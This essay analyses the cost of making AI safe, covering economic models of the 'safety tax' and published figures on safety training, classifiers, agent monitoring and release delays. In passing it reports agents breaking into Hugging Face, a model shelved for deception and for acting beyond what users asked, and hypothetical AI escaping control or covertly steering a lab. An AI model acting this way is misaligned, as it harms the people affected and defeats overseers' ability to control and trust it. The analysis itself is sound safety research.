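In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax for AI will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat to considerably better than people at research and strategic planning. The claim concerns only existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, and Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in it.

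The argument begins with systems about as capable as people, which would have few ways to cause such a catastrophe. Building up independent power would be hard, and so would secretly running a leading AI laboratory, because of the computing required. A system could try to steer an AI company from within, but it would have to keep outwitting staff who were watching for that.

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to be lower again by the time systems are strongly superintelligent. It should then be possible to build minds that mostly think in safe and useful ways and need little supervision, because moderately superintelligent systems would have helped work out how and developers would have had a lot of practice. In the intermediate period, systems would be powerful enough to be extremely dangerous, but the research on controlling them would be incomplete.

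Uneven automation could make this middle period worse. Like Chan and colleagues, Cotton-Barratt thinks AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure. Safety research may also depend more on what Cotton-Barratt calls philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about questions that experiments can't yet settle.

Will Aldred, commenting on the post, doubted that AI would acquire this competence by default. He put the chance at 30% or 40%, even for superintelligent systems that were trying to do what their developers wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that he shared the worry about philosophical questions that experience may not be able to settle, such as those about the nature of ethics. But he argued that whether an AI would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible is a factual question, and that developers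 could train systems to reason about such questions on small problems with known answers.

The reply makes it plausible that the tax will fall, but it depends on skill at small problems carrying over to much larger ones. If that skill does not carry over, the tax could stay at its peak long after the middle period.

### How automated research moves the curve

Better solar panels don't help anyone do research on solar panels, but AI can do both capability research and safety research on AI. The required tax therefore depends on how much it speeds up each:

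new tax = old tax × capability speed-up ÷ safety speed-up

The $100 billion capability level required $50 billion of safety work, a tax of 50%. If AI makes capability work five times as productive and safety work twice as productive, reaching the same level costs $20 billion and the safety work costs $25 billion, so the tax rises to 125%. If the speed-ups are reversed, capability work costs $50 billion and safety work costs $10 billion, so the tax falls to 20%.

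An analyst could instead measure both axes by the work it would have taken before AI did any research. Then if AI sped up capability research more than safety research, the curve would stay where it was, and a company would move along the capability axis faster than its safety work could follow. Either method works, but a graph that measured one axis in pre-AI work and the other in AI-assisted work would be meaningless.

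A high tax matters less when safety research is a small part of the total cost. Leike gives the example of automated safety research that would cost 1% as much as developing the new model. If restrictions on the systems doing the research made them need 11 times the computing, the research would still cost only 11% as much as development. This holds only if the performance tax does not rise with each new generation of models, because a rising tax would make the costs compound.

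AI might also help companies and governments make agreements and check that others keep them. That would not change the curve, but it would let them agree to a higher safety tax.

### How people respond to the cost of safety

The curve shows how much safety work a technology requires, but not how much people will choose to do. Economists have modeled that choice for a whole society, a single developer and several competing developers.

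Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a society that can give up some of its consumption for safety. With the values they use in their simulation, the formula is

yearly risk of catastrophe = constant × A × x²

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people keep. To hold the risk steady while technology grows fourfold, people can keep only half of what they could consume. If it grows a hundredfold, they can keep only a tenth. They still end up with ten times their original consumption, but the share that goes to safety keeps rising. In Cotton-Barratt's terms this is an ongoing problem with no peak.

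The risk can still fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will accept a higher tax. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because society spends less time in the dangerous period. In a later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

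This only weakly supports speeding up AI in particular. The calculation assumes that society chooses its safety spending wisely and that all technologies advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that it does not cover advancing some technologies without others, as would happen if AI sped up capability research more than safety research. Survival also requires the value of extra consumption to shrink quickly enough as people get richer, because otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain.

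A single developer may respond to better safety by taking more risk, as some drivers may do when their cars become safer. Trammell analyses this in *Notes on risk compensation*. Other people do an amount of safety work S, and a laboratory then chooses a capability level C to make this as large as possible:

expected value = (C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The second factor is the chance of survival. C is measured by how much the laboratory values it, a catastrophe counts as zero, and k is the value of life without AI. The best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. If k is 1, the results are as follows:

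| Safety work S | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

If capability has no limit, every increase in safety work makes survival less likely, because the laboratory uses it to build something more dangerous. Further safety work does help once a laboratory has reached a limit on capability. This seems to have happened in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes in total. After aeroplanes became safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, since airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

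Whether this applies to AI depends on how much fear of disaster is holding developers back. A reader objected that developers were showing little restraint and might never show more, in which case safety work would have no restraint to offset. Trammell agreed that restraint was limited but thought there was a good chance it would increase as systems became more dangerous. The model is most useful as a reason not to assume that a developer's capabilities will stay the same when its safety methods improve.

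Competition adds another pressure. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. The formulas are

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't cause one. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

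These formulas produce a risk contour directly. To keep the odds the same, computing for safety has to grow in proportion to computing for performance raised to the power θβ/α. If α and β are both 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, that power is θ. With θ at 2, ten times the computing for performance requires 100 times the computing for safety, so the tax rises tenfold. For the same increase in computing for performance, the tax stays constant with θ at 1 and falls to about a third of its original level with θ at 0.5.

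Jensen and colleagues found that, when developers are identical, making computing more expensive reduces the risk of disaster if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller. The safety tax rises with capability in the first case and falls in the second. When the tax rises, having less computing pushes developers back to systems that are easier to make safe. A single power law can't produce a peak, but the result suggests that if a technology's tax curve has one, more expensive computing would reduce the risk before the peak and increase it afterward.

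Subsidies have less predictable effects. A large enough discount on computing for one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to concentrate on safety. But a small discount can make a disaster more likely, even when it goes to the developer that fears a disaster more, since its rival may put less effort into safety to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues computed what developers would do for many chosen parameter values and checked that each pattern held, but they did not prove these results in general. They also had little evidence that safety improves with computing in the way their formula assumes. To apply the model to AI, researchers would have to estimate α, β and θ by measuring how much protection real safety work has provided and what resources it used.

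## What has making AI safer cost so far?

A realistic safety tax curve would have to match the performance losses, extra computing and delays that safety work has caused in practice. Developers and researchers have published several examples since 2022.

### Lost performance

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the term "alignment tax" for a drop in test scores they saw after training OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions. They hired contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs, then trained GPT-3 to give the kind of answers the contractors preferred. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But InstructGPT did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from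 French.

Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would give people a reason to use models without this training. They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on into the last stage of training. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on one of the affected tests but still did worse on reading comprehension and translation.

Training the largest InstructGPT took little compute, about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.6% of what was used to train GPT-3. This figure is higher than the 0.3% Davidson and colleagues give for the same technique, and it excludes the contractors' pay.

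In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in reasoning models. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model that already reasoned step by step, on about 1,000 harmful questions with suitable responses. They used two sets of examples, DirectRefusal, in which the model has a short, fixed thought and refuses, and SafeChain, in which it reasons at length before answering. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions it gave a harmful answer to.

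| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Learning to reason had made the model far more likely to give harmful answers. Training it on the DirectRefusal examples almost eliminated them, but left the model worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. Training it on the SafeChain examples instead halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by only 7 points. DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers by 30 points more than SafeChain did, but lowered accuracy by 24 points more. Stricter safety training may therefore reduce accuracy much more, although the two sets of examples also differ in other ways.

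Safety training can lower a model's accuracy without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on another model, LIMO-32B, training on SafeChain lowered its accuracy on a science test by 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The training itself took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight chips. Measured by effort, the safety tax was close to zero, and SafeChain did less damage even though it took longer.

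Commercial developers can probably do better than this, because Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, without the mixing that helped InstructGPT. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies, such as not changing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier remedies reduced the loss, though a slight one remained.

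*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a newer remedy for the safety tax, which it defines as the drop in reasoning performance. By this definition, a model that reasons as well after safety training as it did before has no safety tax, however much computing the training took.

### Extra computing

Safeguards outside the model do not change what it can do, but they increase the computing needed for each answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system at Anthropic in which separate AI models, called classifiers, check users' requests and Claude's answers for information about chemical weapons. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In an automated test, they raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to more than 95%. The system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 260.

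Sharma and colleagues also report that testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. That system was an earlier prototype that refused many more harmless requests, so the 23.7% figure does not apply to it.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the cost. In their final system, a simple detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity as it answers. The probe costs almost nothing to run, and only the conversations it finds suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a full classifier. The team compared this with three other systems:

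| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

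If 100 in this table corresponds to the original 23.7%, the final system adds about 0.8% to the cost of running the model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites an Anthropic estimate of roughly 1%.

The evidence for the lower cost is better than the evidence for stronger protection. In about 198,000 queries, testers found one serious weakness in the final system. With a single case, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 28 per million, and the upper end of that range is higher than the older design's measured rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the refusal rate of their own version of the older design was only 0.073%.

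OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's agents, which it expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

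Monitoring's share of OpenAI's total computing depends on how much of its work the company monitors, which OpenAI has not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitoring covers a quarter of all computing, the overhead is 5% of the total, and if it covers three-quarters, 15%. Comparing OpenAI's 20% with Anthropic's 1% doesn't show which company is more efficient, because Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous information in conversations, while OpenAI's monitors look for agents that misbehave over long tasks.

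### Lost time

OpenAI also slowed its work in 2026. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also wrote that making its research systems more secure had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

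In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

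The best reasoning models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. At that pace, a two-week delay sets capability back by about half a point, and a month's delay by a little over one point. This probably overstates the effect of the two-week pause, since other research continued. The effect of holding back the largest run can't be calculated until OpenAI resumes or cancels it.

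If competitors don't slow down too, a delay may hurt a developer more through lost customers than through lost capability. The Next Web reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar slowdown because it considered its own safeguards strong enough.

It is also unclear how much the delays improved safety. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The extra time may have helped, but checking this would require GPT-6.1 Astra's rate in the same tests.

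### Concentrating the tax on a few tasks

Many people expect expensive safety measures to fail commercially, because a company that uses them will lose customers to one that does not. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an essay from 2026, replies that this assumes a company pays the same tax on every task. It could instead reserve very expensive, very safe AI agents for the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. The overall cost is

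extra cost = share of computing on critical tasks × (cost multiplier − 1)

Suppose every task normally uses the same amount of computing:

| Share of tasks treated as critical | Extra cost if they cost 10 times as much | Extra cost if they cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |

The argument therefore depends on treating only a very small share of tasks as critical. If each critical task costs 100 times the usual amount, a company's bill rises by about 10% when it treats 0.1% of its tasks as critical, and almost doubles when it treats 1% that way.

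Critical tasks may also be unusually large. The essay's examples include developing new AI models and moving a major company database. If the critical 0.1% of tasks each need 50 times as much computing as the average task, they make up 5% of all computing. Using 100 times as much computing on each of them would then add 495% to the total.

The essay suggests keeping the share small by getting better at recognising which tasks are critical and by organising work so that little of it is critical. Companies do the latter when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and have everyone else send them requests. A government could also require developers to use approved agents for certain sensitive decisions.

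The main objection, noted in the essay, is that the risk may be spread across too many tasks. Suppose the expensive agents make critical tasks 100 times safer. If those tasks carry 90% of the total risk, the total falls to about 11% of its original level. If they carry only half, it falls to just over 50% for the same extra cost.

When a reader asked which tasks were in the "top" few per cent, the author gave the example of work on a production database, especially one for a nuclear weapons programme. People can recognise such a task in advance because the damage from a mistake would be obvious. Deliberate misbehaviour is harder to predict, because a model could try to escape human control during any task that gave it suitable tools, including a routine one.

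OpenAI's experience partly supports the objection. The company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. After the Hugging Face incident, it began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It later added all use of Astra with tools. This suggests that OpenAI no longer wanted to rely on identifying the riskiest work in advance.

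Anthropic's newer classifiers partly avoid the problem. A probe that takes little compute checks every conversation, and only the suspicious ones go to a second classifier that takes more. Nobody has to know beforehand which conversations will be dangerous, but the approach works only where the probe is accurate enough to detect danger when it appears. If the probe missed a tenth of dangerous conversations, no improvement to the second classifier would catch them.

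### Why these costs do not make a curve

The published costs cover different kinds of safety work and use different units:

| Safety work | Published cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.6% of GPT-3's training compute | Making a model follow instructions |
| DirectRefusal | 31 points of accuracy | Making a reasoning model refuse harmful requests |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | About 1% of the computing used to run the model | Blocking jailbreaks |
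| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute being monitored | Catching agents that misbehave |
| OpenAI's pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning | Securing research systems |

Converting lost accuracy into training compute requires strong assumptions. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro by about 2.2. If the same were true of GPQA, where DirectRefusal cut accuracy from 58.6% to 35.4%, making up the loss would take about 16 times the training compute. Making up SafeChain's smaller loss would take about 2.3 times. So ten minutes of safety training could count as a tax of nearly zero if measured by the work done, or 1,500% if measured by the compute needed to recover the lost performance.

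Each figure also covers only one method, whereas a safety tax curve requires the total for everything a developer must do. A company might need safety training, classifiers, monitoring and secure research systems. It can add up the computing they use, but not the protection they provide, because some may stop the same attacks and others may leave the same gap.

Another problem is that the figures are for different levels of safety. Cunningham and colleagues provide the closest thing to a fair comparison. Two of their systems protected the same model, Claude Opus 4, and had almost the same rate of serious weaknesses, at 8.9 and 8.8 per million queries, but the newer one needed less than a fifth of the computing. This shows how far improved methods reduced the computing needed for a given level of safety on one model. To draw a curve, researchers would also need to know how the computing needed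 changes as models become more capable.

The published costs may also be unusually low, since companies are unlikely to adopt methods they can't afford. These costs reflect what developers chose to spend, which may be less than safety required.

A developer could start to measure how the cost of safety changes with capability by fixing one safety target, such as withstanding 30 hours of expert attack. It could then find the cheapest safeguards that meet this target for several models of different capability, using the same testers and methods each time. The results would cover only one kind of harm.
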